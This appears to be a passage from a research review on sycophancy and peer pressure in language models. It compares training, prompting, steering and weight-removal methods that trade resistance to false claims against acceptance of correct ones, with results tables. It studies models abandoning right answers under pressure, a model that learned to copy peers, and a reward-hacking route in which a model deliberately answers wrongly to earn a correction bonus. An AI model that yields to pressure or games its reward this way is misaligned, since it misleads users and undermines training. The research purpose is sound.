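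Resist-only training again makes the model resist too much, but how much this hurts accuracy depends on how often the model starts out right. Suppose a teammate contradicts every answer, wrongly when the model is right and correctly when it is wrong. On knowledge questions, the untrained model would finish with 63% right, the resist-only model with 43% and the Holistic model with 66%. On safety questions, the figures would be 24%, 90% and 84%, in the same order. The resist-only model does best on safety because it starts with 90% right and has few mistakes to correct.

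Tan and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with smaller portions of the data. For knowledge, the results make the case for two-sided training weaker than the main comparison suggests.

| Training | Pairs | Knowledge: resistance | Acceptance | Safety: resistance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist-only, 20% of data | 5,404 | 27.9 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| Resist-only, 40% | 10,764 | 75.8 | 50.2 | 98.0 | 10.4 |
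| Holistic, 20% | 10,234 | 15.7 | 96.5 | 75.4 | 86.4 |
| Holistic, 100% | 48,332 | 26.5 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

On knowledge questions, resist-only training on a fifth of its data beat the full Holistic training in both directions. On this evidence, a developer could have got the same balance by stopping one-sided training early. On safety, the full Holistic model did better than the lightly trained resist-only model, accepting 70% of corrections rather than 65% at about the same resistance. The Holistic model trained on a fifth of the data had the best average of the two rates, at 81%, so more data didn't help overall.

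### Bare pressure against real evidence

DuET-PD counts any message that offers the right answer as a good reason to switch. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard and distinguishes two kinds of changed answer. *Unsupported yielding* is giving up a right answer when the user pushes back without new information, so its rate is 100% minus the resistance rate. *Rational updating* is correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence for the right one, so its rate is an acceptance rate for messages that contain evidence.

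The simulated user applies pressure by saying "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, then asking whether the model is sure. The user supplies evidence by introducing a passage as a reference note. In a variation, the user puts "I think" before the same passage, as if it were the user's own claim.

The questions come from TruthfulQA, PopQA (mostly obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). The evidence is a passage from Wikipedia, an explanation of the claim or a worked solution. For example, a model asked what Magdeburg is the capital of receives a note saying that the city is the capital of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, so the model only has to read the answer.

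Ma and colleagues trained four models on preference pairs that reward resisting pressure, on pairs that reward updating, and on both together. Training on only one kind of pair did the clearest damage in Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER. The table gives the percentage-point changes in yielding (lower is better) and updating (higher is better) on questions kept out of training.

| Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user's claim |
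|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Update only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training against pressure alone made the model much worse at using evidence. Training on both pressure and evidence kept most of the gain in resistance without this loss. On PopQA, though, the same pressure-only training cut the model's yielding to pressure by 42 points and raised its updating on evidence by 10 to 11 points.

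Training on both kinds of example still failed in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, meaning that at least one of the three measures improved and at least one got worse.

| Model | Yielding before training | Updating from a note before training | Datasets on which joint training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 1 of 4 |
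| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 3 of 4 |

Some of these failures are much worse than others. Gemma's only failure was on EX-FEVER, and few people would call it one, because updating from notes fell by just 0.5 points, or about two questions, while yielding fell by 15 points and updating from the user's claims rose by 5. Llama-3.2's failures are serious, with updating from notes down 24 points on EX-FEVER and 18 on AQuA. Llama-3.1's yielding rose by 11 points on AQuA, and Qwen3's rose by 17.5 points on TruthfulQA and by 7 to 8 on PopQA and AQuA.

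### Do the same parts of a model drive both behaviors?

Ma and colleagues suspected that yielding and updating are hard to separate because the same parts of a model produce both. They looked at neurons, which are single units inside a model's layers, and attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another.

For each part, they estimated how much its response to the user's follow-up message moved the model between the right answer and a particular wrong one. They measured the model's leaning by the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, m, and scored each part by

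(activity with the message − activity without it) × (change in m per unit of activity)

averaged over many questions. Suppose pressure raises a neuron's activity from 0.2 to 0.7, and each extra unit of activity would lower m by 0.4. The neuron's score is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2, so it pushes the model slightly towards the wrong answer.

The researchers listed the 50 neurons with the largest scores in either direction for yielding, and the 50 for updating. On TruthfulQA, the two lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, and the equivalent lists of attention heads shared 26 to 35. Two random lists of 50 neurons would almost never share even one. To check that the neurons matter, they ran models without a follow-up message but copied in the activity of the top 5,000 neurons from a run that had one. On PopQA, this reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect, while copying random neurons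 did almost nothing.

Random neurons are a weak comparison, however. Both lists rank neurons by their effect on the choice between a right and a wrong answer, so neurons that help produce any answer could appear on both without having much to do with disagreement. Shapira and colleagues provide a better control. They searched two models for the 1,000 parameters whose removal should most reduce deference to users, then searched again for those responsible for updating from reliable sources. About a third of the parameters were the same. Repeating the first search with different examples gave 70% to 85% overlap, while a search based on recalling facts gave far less. So the two behaviors seem to share some machinery, though much of it is separate.

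Ma and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two kinds of message shift a model's internal activity. The average cosine between them ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the researchers measured both shifts from a conversation with no follow-up message, so both include the effect of receiving any follow-up at all, which alone would make the directions look alike.

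Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, used a similar measure to compare the direction linked to abandoning right answers with the direction linked to correcting wrong ones, and got a cosine of 0.785. Lee withdrew the result because the cosine was still 0.6 to 0.9 after Lee shuffled the labels, which should have removed any real relationship.

Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct after being asked "Are you sure?", then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the models had to reply briefly, the classifier improved on predictions based on their confidence alone, as one would expect if the two behaviors shared a cause. When the models had room to finish their reasoning, it gave no improvement. With longer replies, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected also rose from 12% to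 43%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8% to 14%. The two behaviors may therefore overlap most when models answer without much reasoning.

Finally, Ma and colleagues tried to separate the behaviors by steering, or adding a direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. They removed the part of each direction that pointed along the other, so that steering one behavior would affect the other less. They counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and updating from both notes and the user's claims improved. Separating the directions increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

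The gains are even smaller than they sound, because the steering test used only the 120 held-out TruthfulQA questions. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B lowered yielding by 9.4 points (five questions) and raised the two updating measures by 4.5 points (three questions) and 1.5 points (one question). Qwen3's only selective setting gained one question on each updating measure. Gemma's best result came without separating the directions.

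### Why the results differ

The three studies have fairly consistent results for Llama-3.1-8B. Persuasion-Balanced Training made it much firmer without making it less accepting, Holistic DPO had nearly the same effect on safety questions, and Ma and colleagues' joint training improved all three of their measures on three of four datasets. The results differ mostly on harder knowledge questions and other models.

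Part of the difference comes from what each experiment counts as a good reason to change an answer. Holistic DPO rewards a model for accepting a bare claim about the correct answer if the claim is true. Ma and colleagues' pressure messages have much the same form, but they are always false, so accepting one is always a mistake. Neither experiment tells the model how reliable the other side is, which it would need to know to decide how much weight to give a bare claim.

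The evidence in Ma and colleagues' test is also always true, and they acknowledge that false and conflicting evidence falls outside their set-up. A model could therefore get a perfect score by following every note and ignoring every "Are you sure?", without judging whether a note is any good. That rule should be easier to learn than telling true arguments from false ones that look the same. When joint training fails to teach it, the training itself is a likely cause, as well as any entanglement inside the model.

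The two experiments built their training pairs differently, which may help explain their results. Tan and colleagues used every training question and marked Llama's own replies as the worse ones in each pair, so the model saw its mistakes alongside better replies. Ma and colleagues write that they built their pairs from each model's behavior before training. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 1,347 of their training questions correctly and kept about 336 of those answers under pressure, and they report 336 pairs for resisting pressure. The counts for the other three models also match to within a few pairs. So these pairs seem to come only from questions where the model already kept its right answer under pressure. On EX-FEVER, where Llama-3.1-8B gave up 91% of its right answers, that would leave about 55 examples and exclude the questions it most needed to learn from, those where it gave up a right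 answer.

Ma and colleagues also had far less data, using 1,211 to 1,792 pairs per model for joint training, compared with 48,332 for Holistic DPO. They went through it three times at 50 times the learning rate, so each pair had a larger effect. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used only 3,554 training examples, and Tan and colleagues' smaller runs did about as well as their full one. The mix of examples doesn't explain much either. Qwen3 had more examples of resisting pressure than of updating (1,006 against 786), yet it yielded more often after joint training on three datasets.

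Ma and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 was the hardest case because it already did well. Before training, it yielded only 6% of the time on PopQA and 4% on AQuA, so it had little room to improve. This explains why it didn't improve much, but not why it got worse. It also doesn't fit the results of their second training method, supervised fine-tuning on the better replies alone, which made Qwen3 yield less on three of the four datasets and improved its updating on all three. Qwen3's trouble with the first method, Direct Preference Optimization, therefore probably came more from how that method used the pairs than from how good the model already was.

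## Why do instructions to stand firm also make models harder to correct?

Without retraining a model, a developer can tell it in the prompt not to give in to its teammates. Such instructions help models keep their right answers, but also make them keep more of their wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured both effects in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*.

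The researchers tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions without answer options. Each model first answered alone. It then saw the question again with answers the researchers had written for four "other AI assistants". The assistants gave a wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong.

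The table gives the share of right answers that the models replaced with their teammates' wrong answer.

| Teammates | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

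The second prompt didn't include the model's own first answer, which probably raised these rates, as it did for Gemma in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

Lucky guesses also raise the multiple-choice rates. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. Among answers that a model had kept against one wrong teammate, four wrong teammates still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Counting only those answers excludes some that the model knew but held weakly, as well as guesses, so the rates for all the answers the models knew are probably somewhat higher.

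Hussain and Nielbo did not include a control in which the models simply answered again. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran this control on six smaller models. When asked to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3% of their right answers. When the prompt instead contained six unattributed lines stating a wrong answer, they abandoned 66.5%. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered this to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of the effect came from the stated answer itself, so an instruction not to defer to teammates may address only a small part of the cause.

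### Does sounding certain help?

Hussain and Nielbo's simulated teammates were less persuasive when they said they were absolutely certain. This held for 21 of the 23 models on MMLU and GPQA and for all 23 on SimpleQA. The researchers conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence and a claim of certainty as a reason for suspicion.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The "reason" was only that the answer aligned with the standard interpretation, and including it made teammates more persuasive to just 12 to 16 of the models, depending on the dataset.

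The result for certainty is more consistent, but it comes from a single wording, and other experiments seem to conflict with it. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), assertive phrasing raised one model's error rate by 16 points compared with hedged phrasing, or by 27 points when the message also gave a rationale. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that casually assertive objections changed models' answers 84.5% of the time, whether or not the objections were right.

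These results may be compatible. "The answer is A" is already assertive, so Hussain and Nielbo compared a confident statement with an exaggerated one, not with a hesitant one. Messages might become more persuasive as hedges are removed, then less persuasive once the certainty sounds overdone. None of these experiments covers the whole range from hesitant to exaggerated.

### Six methods and what each one costs

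Hussain and Nielbo then tested six ways of making models more resistant, the first four taken from earlier work:

- **Devil's Advocate** replaces one of the four teammates with a dissenter who gives a different wrong answer.
- **Question Distillation** tells the model to focus on the question and the facts and to ignore how the others framed their answers.
- **Empowered Persona** tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert who doesn't defer to others just because they agree.
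- **Reflection** asks the model to reconsider the question on its own merits before answering.
- **Anchored Reconsideration** tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.
- **Reasoning-first** asks the model to work through the question step by step and then answer.

With the first five methods, the model has to answer immediately. The table shows how much each method changed the resistance and acceptance rates, in percentage points. The first row gives the rates with no method applied.

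| Method | MMLU: resistance | Acceptance | GPQA: resistance | Acceptance | SimpleQA: resistance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (rate)* | *74.9* | *59.6* | *41.1* | *70.0* | *17.8* | *94.3* |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
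| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reflection raised resistance the most, but on the two multiple-choice sets it lowered acceptance by about two points for every point it added to resistance. This trade can still improve accuracy if the models start out right often enough. For example, teammates might contradict every answer, wrongly when the model is right and correctly when it is wrong. On MMLU, where the models start out right about 75% of the time, Reflection would then save 0.75 × 7.9 = 5.9 points of accuracy and lose 0.25 × 15.3 = 3.8, a net gain of about 2. On GPQA, where they start out right 37% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 7 points.

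Devil's Advocate barely helped, and it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU. Yet a dissenter who gave the right answer reduced the share of answers overturned from 22.8% to 15.3%. So a dissenter seems to help by naming the right answer, not by breaking up the majority. (Soffer and colleagues found no clear benefit even from an ally who was right.)

Anchored Reconsideration is the most surprising failure, because Hussain and Nielbo wrote it to be fair to both sides. Under this instruction, the model should switch only for a specific reason. But the teammates in this test gave no reasons, and the model had to answer immediately, without room to look for one. Taken literally, the instruction therefore amounted almost to "never switch". It might do better with teammates who explain their answers.

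### Why the results fall near a line

Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against acceptance for the five immediate-answer methods and the unmodified models. A downward-sloping straight line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance, depending on the dataset. They call this line a frontier because a method on it can increase resistance only by reducing acceptance.

They argue that a model answering immediately has only its own inclination and its teammates' answer to go on. Teammates use the same words whether they are right or wrong, so an instruction that makes the model favor its own answer more does so in both cases.

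Suppose a model holds each answer with a certain strength and switches if the strength is below a cut-off. The strengths of its right answers are spread evenly from 30 to 100, and those of its wrong answers from 0 to 70. With a cut-off of 50, it keeps 71% of its right answers and gives up 71% of its wrong ones. If an instruction to stand firm lowers the cut-off to 40, it keeps 86% of the right ones but gives up only 57% of the wrong ones. Moving the cut-off can't raise both figures above 71%, which would require making right answers stronger or wrong answers weaker.

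The tradeoff between resistance and acceptance is looser than the name "frontier" suggests. On MMLU, Question Distillation and Anchored Reconsideration raised resistance by nearly the same amount, but Question Distillation lowered acceptance only about half as much. With only six points per dataset, it is hard to say whether that difference is real. Wording may therefore matter somewhat, though none of the five immediate-answer methods raised both rates on any dataset.

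### When reasoning improves both rates

Working through a question can give a model information that an instruction can't. If the model calculates that the answer is 7, it can reject a teammate's 6 and accept a teammate's 7, regardless of its first answer.

On average across MMLU, Reasoning-first raised both rates by only 2 to 3 points, and either gain could be due to chance. Hussain and Nielbo then separated the 20 subjects where a student can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

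| MMLU subjects | Resistance without reasoning | With reasoning | Acceptance without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 70.7 | 77.9 | 62.9 | 72.5 |
| Recall | 76.3 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

Reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6 on the derivable subjects, but made no clear difference to either on the recall subjects. It also did not raise both on GPQA, where many questions require a derivation but the models seldom complete one correctly.

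The researchers chose this split after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU but not on the other two datasets, so it is less convincing than if they had predicted it. When they checked the split, a rater who knew only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the difference between the two groups appeared in each half of the subject list. The 95% interval for the gain in acceptance is still wide, from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

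The gain in acceptance also may not mean that models used their teammates' answers better. The models gave their initial answers immediately, so reasoning alone would have corrected some of the wrong ones, and these count as accepted corrections. A condition with reasoning but no teammates would show how many there were. Hussain and Nielbo's recommendation that a model finish its derivation before seeing other answers seems sensible, but in their experiment the models saw the other answers first.

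In other studies, reasoning had mixed effects. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the teammates were wrong, and that asking models to reflect before a final revision made them less likely to change their answers at all. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning stayed correct through eight turns of pressure even as their answers became wrong.

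*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a closer link between a model's reasoning and its answer. When three models gave up correct answers about mathematical images under pressure, the researchers replaced the reasoning behind each new answer with the model's own correct reasoning from before the pressure. The models then returned to the right answer 79% of the time, even with the user's objection still in the prompt. GPT-5.4-Mini recovered only about half of its answers, while the Gemini and Grok models recovered almost all of theirs.

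### What this means for trivia

Most trivia resembles the Bentley question, which depends on recall, rather than the boron question, which arithmetic can settle. On SimpleQA, the closest of the three datasets to trivia, Reasoning-first acted much like an instruction to stand firm, raising resistance by 5.9 points and lowering acceptance by 7.3.

SimpleQA exaggerates the problem because its questions are very hard. Working alone, the models answered only 9.4% of them correctly, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' untrained models answered 54% to 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly. A model that is usually wrong has good reason to accept most corrections. How often teammates overturned a right answer also depended on the kind of answer: 77.5% of the time for numbers, 74.4% for dates and 59.8% for people's names. Names were probably overturned less often because they give a model more to compare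 with the clues in a question.

Hussain and Nielbo predict that looking answers up would raise both rates in cases where reasoning doesn't, because the check would no longer depend on what the model can work out. They haven't tested this. Models would also need to trust looked-up answers the right amount, and current models may trust them too much.

### Whose claims do models follow?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a tempting wrong answer, and varied the sentence's stated source.

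The models followed a false claim more often when it came from a user than from a friend of the user, and much more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or several independent sources. A false result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive. A user who only said that a tool had returned the answer influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool did. A teammate could therefore gain a lot of influence just by claiming to have looked something up.

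The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record, which is the direction the switching rule requires. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source.

The models followed users about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. The researchers checked that the models understood this instruction and could act on it, so the result isn't explained by models ignoring it. In one check, a model could choose an option that earned 0.8 points only if the user received the reply, or one that always earned 0.4 points.

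Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to follow a user's false belief is mostly part of a wider tendency to revise answers in response to new information. If so, a prompt telling a model to resist only users should also make it less responsive to other sources. They tested two such prompts, one gentle and one forceful, and a method that adjusts a model's internal activity. Across these changes, the drop in following users was closely correlated with the drop in following credible sources (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two open ones).

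The prompts also made the models less accurate on ordinary TriviaQA questions, even when nobody disagreed with their answers. The gentle prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 62% to 37%, and the forceful one lowered it to 54%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 40% to 22% with the gentle prompt and to 20% with the forceful one.

A similar pattern appears across models. Opus 5 followed users much less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed credible sources much less often (27% against 98%). On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Opus 5 therefore accepted at most 54% of the corrections, even if it followed credible sources only on those questions. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the corrections, but it must also have adopted at least 96% of the wrong answers. A test that used only users' false beliefs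 would rank Opus 5 far ahead and would not show how many corrections it refused.

### Removing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues also tested what happens when 1,000 parameters, or weights, linked to deference are removed from two open models. To choose the weights, they collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user. They then estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would reduce the probability of those replies. Removing w changes ℓ, the negative logarithm of a reply's probability, by approximately −w × ∂ℓ/∂w. Out of several billion weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 others with the highest estimates to zero.

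Setting selected weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the share of answers that changed under pressure from a user from 57% to 38% on new questions, while TriviaQA accuracy stayed at about 62%. Zeroing 1,000 similar but randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. But the models with the selected weights zeroed also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved such a source.

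When Llama started out wrong, a reliable source that gave the right answer raised that answer's log-odds by an average of 6.14 before the change and 2.86 after it. With these increases, an answer that started with a probability of 1% would reach 82% before the change and 15% after it.

The balance between benefit and harm differed between the two models. In Llama, the influence of correct claims from reliable sources fell by 53%, while the influence of users' wrong claims fell by 35%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the influence of correct claims fell by 25% and that of wrong claims by 42%. Accepting correct claims and accepting wrong ones are linked in both models, but a method can reduce one more than the other.

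### Turning down claims and turning up passages

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to separate the two behaviors without retraining. In one example, a model says the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame opened in 1995. The researchers give it a passage they edited to support 1987, and a user adds that a professor said 2010. Their benchmark counts 1987 as correct because it rewards following the passage.

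Their method runs the model twice. In the first run, the model copies out the user's claim and the part of the passage that answers the question. In the second run, it answers the question while the method adjusts its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. If the claim has a share s of the attention and the method multiplies its weight by α, the new share is

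αs/(1 − (1 − α)s)

With α = 0.3, the method reduces a claim's share of the attention from 40% to 0.12/0.72, or about 17%, and increases the passage's share. In the Hall of Fame example, the method changed Qwen3.8-27B's answer from 2010 to September 1987.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed a wrong claim or used an edited passage, before and after.

| Model | Followed the claim | Used the passage |
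|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.3 → 10.8 | 50.3 → 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5 → 6.0 | 50.5 → 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.9 → 4.4 | 40.8 → 53.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13.8 → 8.6 | 58.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.1 → 4.3 | 57.0 → 62.6 |

All five models improved on both measures. Adjusting the same number of randomly chosen words made most of the models worse, so the improvement depended on finding the right text.

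A plain instruction also helped in a two-turn version of the test, where He and colleagues told models to follow any supplied passage and not to treat someone's belief as evidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, this widened the gap between how often the model used passages and how often it followed claims from 9 points to 39. Attention steering widened it to 57. An instruction can evidently make a model selective if the messages to trust look different from the messages to ignore, but in Hussain and Nielbo's test, messages from right and wrong teammates looked the same.

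That difference limits what the method can do for a trivia team. It reduces the influence of any statement of what someone believes the answer is, so a teammate who correctly proposed Martin Peters would lose influence too. The test couldn't detect this harm or measure the acceptance rate, because He and colleagues left out every question that a model first answered wrongly. They also acknowledge that they didn't study information of uncertain reliability. Since their edited passages support false answers, a model that had learned to check passages against its own knowledge would do worse on this benchmark.

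### Does the trade-off apply to training?

Hussain and Nielbo drew their line through results from prompting models. Prompts leave a model's weights unchanged, but training can change what the model knows and how it uses that knowledge, so the line may be a poor guide to the effects of training. Some results support this objection. Two-sided preference training raised Llama-3.1-70B's resistance by 26 points and its acceptance by 7. However, Ma and colleagues found that training on both behaviors often improved one at the expense of the other.

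However, a large improvement in one rate with no loss in the other doesn't prove that a model has become a better judge. In the cut-off example, a model with a cut-off of 100 always gives in. Lowering the cut-off to 70 lets it keep 43% of its right answers while still giving up all of its wrong ones, but doesn't make it any better at telling them apart. Models that start out very easy to persuade, as many small ones do, can easily make gains of this kind.

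Some evidence of the trade-off also comes from outside prompting. Among the 23 models, before any instruction, the more accurate ones resisted more (a correlation of 0.67 on MMLU) and accepted less (−0.42). These models were trained differently, but their developers may not have tried to raise both rates. Shapira and colleagues removed weights and still lost useful corrections, but this is much cruder than training, which can also teach a model new distinctions.

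A lack of information should limit training too. If a model knows nothing about a question, and right and wrong teammates write the same way and have the same track record, no training can teach it which ones to believe. Training can help more when the model partly knows the answer, because the model can learn to rely on its knowledge when it is strong and defer when it is weak.

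## What should a reinforcement-learning reward pay for?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to keep its answer and when to switch only if the better choice earns a higher reward on average. Three simple calculations show when it does. They don't come from the studies discussed after them.

Suppose a model and a teammate disagree, and the model's answer is right with probability m and the teammate's with probability t. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is m for keeping the answer and t for switching. Switching has the higher expected reward exactly when the teammate is more likely to be right, which is the basic switching rule. A plain outcome reward therefore already favors the right choice, without a bonus for accepting corrections or resisting falsehoods. The model isn't told m or t, though, so it has to learn to estimate them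 from many scored attempts.

A developer who finds a model too stubborn might add a bonus, b, whenever it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Switching now earns t(1 + b) and keeping still earns m, so switching pays more when

t/m > 1/(1 + b)

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus a bonus b for changing a wrong answer to a right one. When its answer differs from a teammate's, let m be the probability that its own is right and t the probability that the teammate's is. With b = 1, the model gains by switching whenever t is more than half of m. If m is 0.5 and t is 0.3, the expected reward is 0.6 for switching and 0.5 for keeping. The model learns to switch, and its accuracy on such questions falls from 50% to 30%. Subtracting b for changing a right answer to a wrong one fixes this, because the expected reward for switching becomes t + b(t − m), which exceeds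 m only when t does.

The bonus also makes reward hacking possible. If training adjusts the initial answer too, a model that could answer correctly at first can instead give a wrong answer, correct it and receive 1 + b rather than 1. The matching penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the model abandons a right initial answer. Adding a reward of at least b for a right initial answer does prevent it.

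The mix of training questions also matters. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions and its teammate on 60%, with independent errors. Out of 100 questions, only the model is right on 32 and only the teammate on 12. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the teammate are therefore 12 to 32, or 0.375 to 1. If the training data contain equal numbers of the two cases, the model learns odds of 1 to 1 and accepts too readily. It will switch after any message that is slightly more typical of right teammates than of wrong ones, when it should switch only if the message is at least 2.7 times as typical. A model weaker than its teammates would resist too much. Persuasion-Balanced Training used an even mix for both training and its balanced test, so the test couldn't detect this kind of error.

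Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Epistemic Context Learning* how strongly the mix of training examples can shape a model. They trained Qwen 2.5-3B with a reward for correct answers, sampling several replies to each question and making those that scored above the group's average more likely. During training, one of the model's two peers was always right and the other was always wrong, so the model could always find the right answer among theirs. It then scored 73% on a set of math problems when it could see both peers' answers. When both peers were wrong, it scored 5.4%, or about 4 problems out of 74, although a version trained without peers solved 65% on its own. The model had apparently learned to pick one of its peers' answers instead of working out its own. Some of this copying may predate training, since untrained models also often follow unanimous peers.

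### Outcome rewards in a simulated quiz

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a multiple-choice quiz with three to six simulated peers. The researchers first record the model's own answer to each question and write the peers' answers based on it. They then show the model those answers along with four past rounds. Each peer repeats the model's answer, gives a tempting wrong one, or disagrees in an "easy" way, which means giving an implausible wrong answer if the model was right and the correct answer if it was wrong.

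In KAIROS, a peer's trust level is the share of past rounds in which it agreed with the model, whether or not the model was right. If the model got two of the four past questions wrong, a peer that got all four right would have a trust level of 50%, while a peer that matched every answer, including both mistakes, would have 100%. Agreement with a usually accurate model is ordinarily some evidence that a peer is reliable, but it is no evidence in this quiz because the researchers choose each peer's current behavior at random, whatever its trust level.

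The models relied on whether peers had agreed with them before anyway. When peers proposed a tempting wrong answer, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had always disagreed with it before, and 54% if they had always agreed.

Song and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, either on examples of correct answers or with an outcome reward. The table gives their average accuracy over four kinds of question. (For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning, the paper's summary gives 53.5%, but its detailed results give 40%, which the table uses.)

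| Training | Alone | With peers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 52.4 | 4.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 45.1 | 9.0 |
| Outcome reward, with peers in training | 65.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 |

The outcome reward raised accuracy with peers by about 8 points and accuracy without them by 9, so the models mostly became better at answering questions, not at handling peers. According to the paper's abstract, this training made models less robust, meaning that they lost a larger share of their accuracy when they had peers. But over all the questions, that share was about 7% both before and after training.

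The claim does hold for reasoning questions, where peers lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 points for untrained models, 5.5 points for models trained with peers, and 11.5 points for models trained without peers. The drop grew partly because training with peers raised the models' accuracy when answering alone from 43% to 65%, leaving more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. Each peer was also right only a third of the time, so a model had little to gain from listening and more to lose as it improved. Models trained without peers also had no practice at ignoring bad advice.

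Song and colleagues also tried training on selected questions. For the three Qwen models, the drop on reasoning questions was 5.3 points after training on all questions and 13.3 after training only on those the model had first answered wrongly. This fits the calculation about training mixes, because training only on wrongly answered questions never rewarded keeping the initial answer. But training only on questions where the model had low confidence led to almost the same drop, and both selections left less training data.

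### Rewarding the answer that follows a challenge

The outcome reward did little to improve how models handle peers, even if it already favors the right choice. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) offer an explanation in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, where they find that the reward has to depend on an answer given after a disagreement.

In this method, a model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It then judges whether the objection's answer is correct and gives a final answer. The model earns 1 for a right initial answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a right judgment. It loses 0.5 for giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid objection. Because these two penalties are equal, switching still has the higher expected reward only when the objection's answer is more likely to be right than the initial one.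 If only giving up a right answer were penalized, the objection's answer would have to be more than 1.5 times as likely to be right.

The researchers tested the trained models against 17 challengers, most of which they had never met in training.

| Model | Resistance | Acceptance | Gain in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 → 88.9 | 84.1 → 53.3 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1 → 89.5 | 93.2 → 55.4 | 15.4 |

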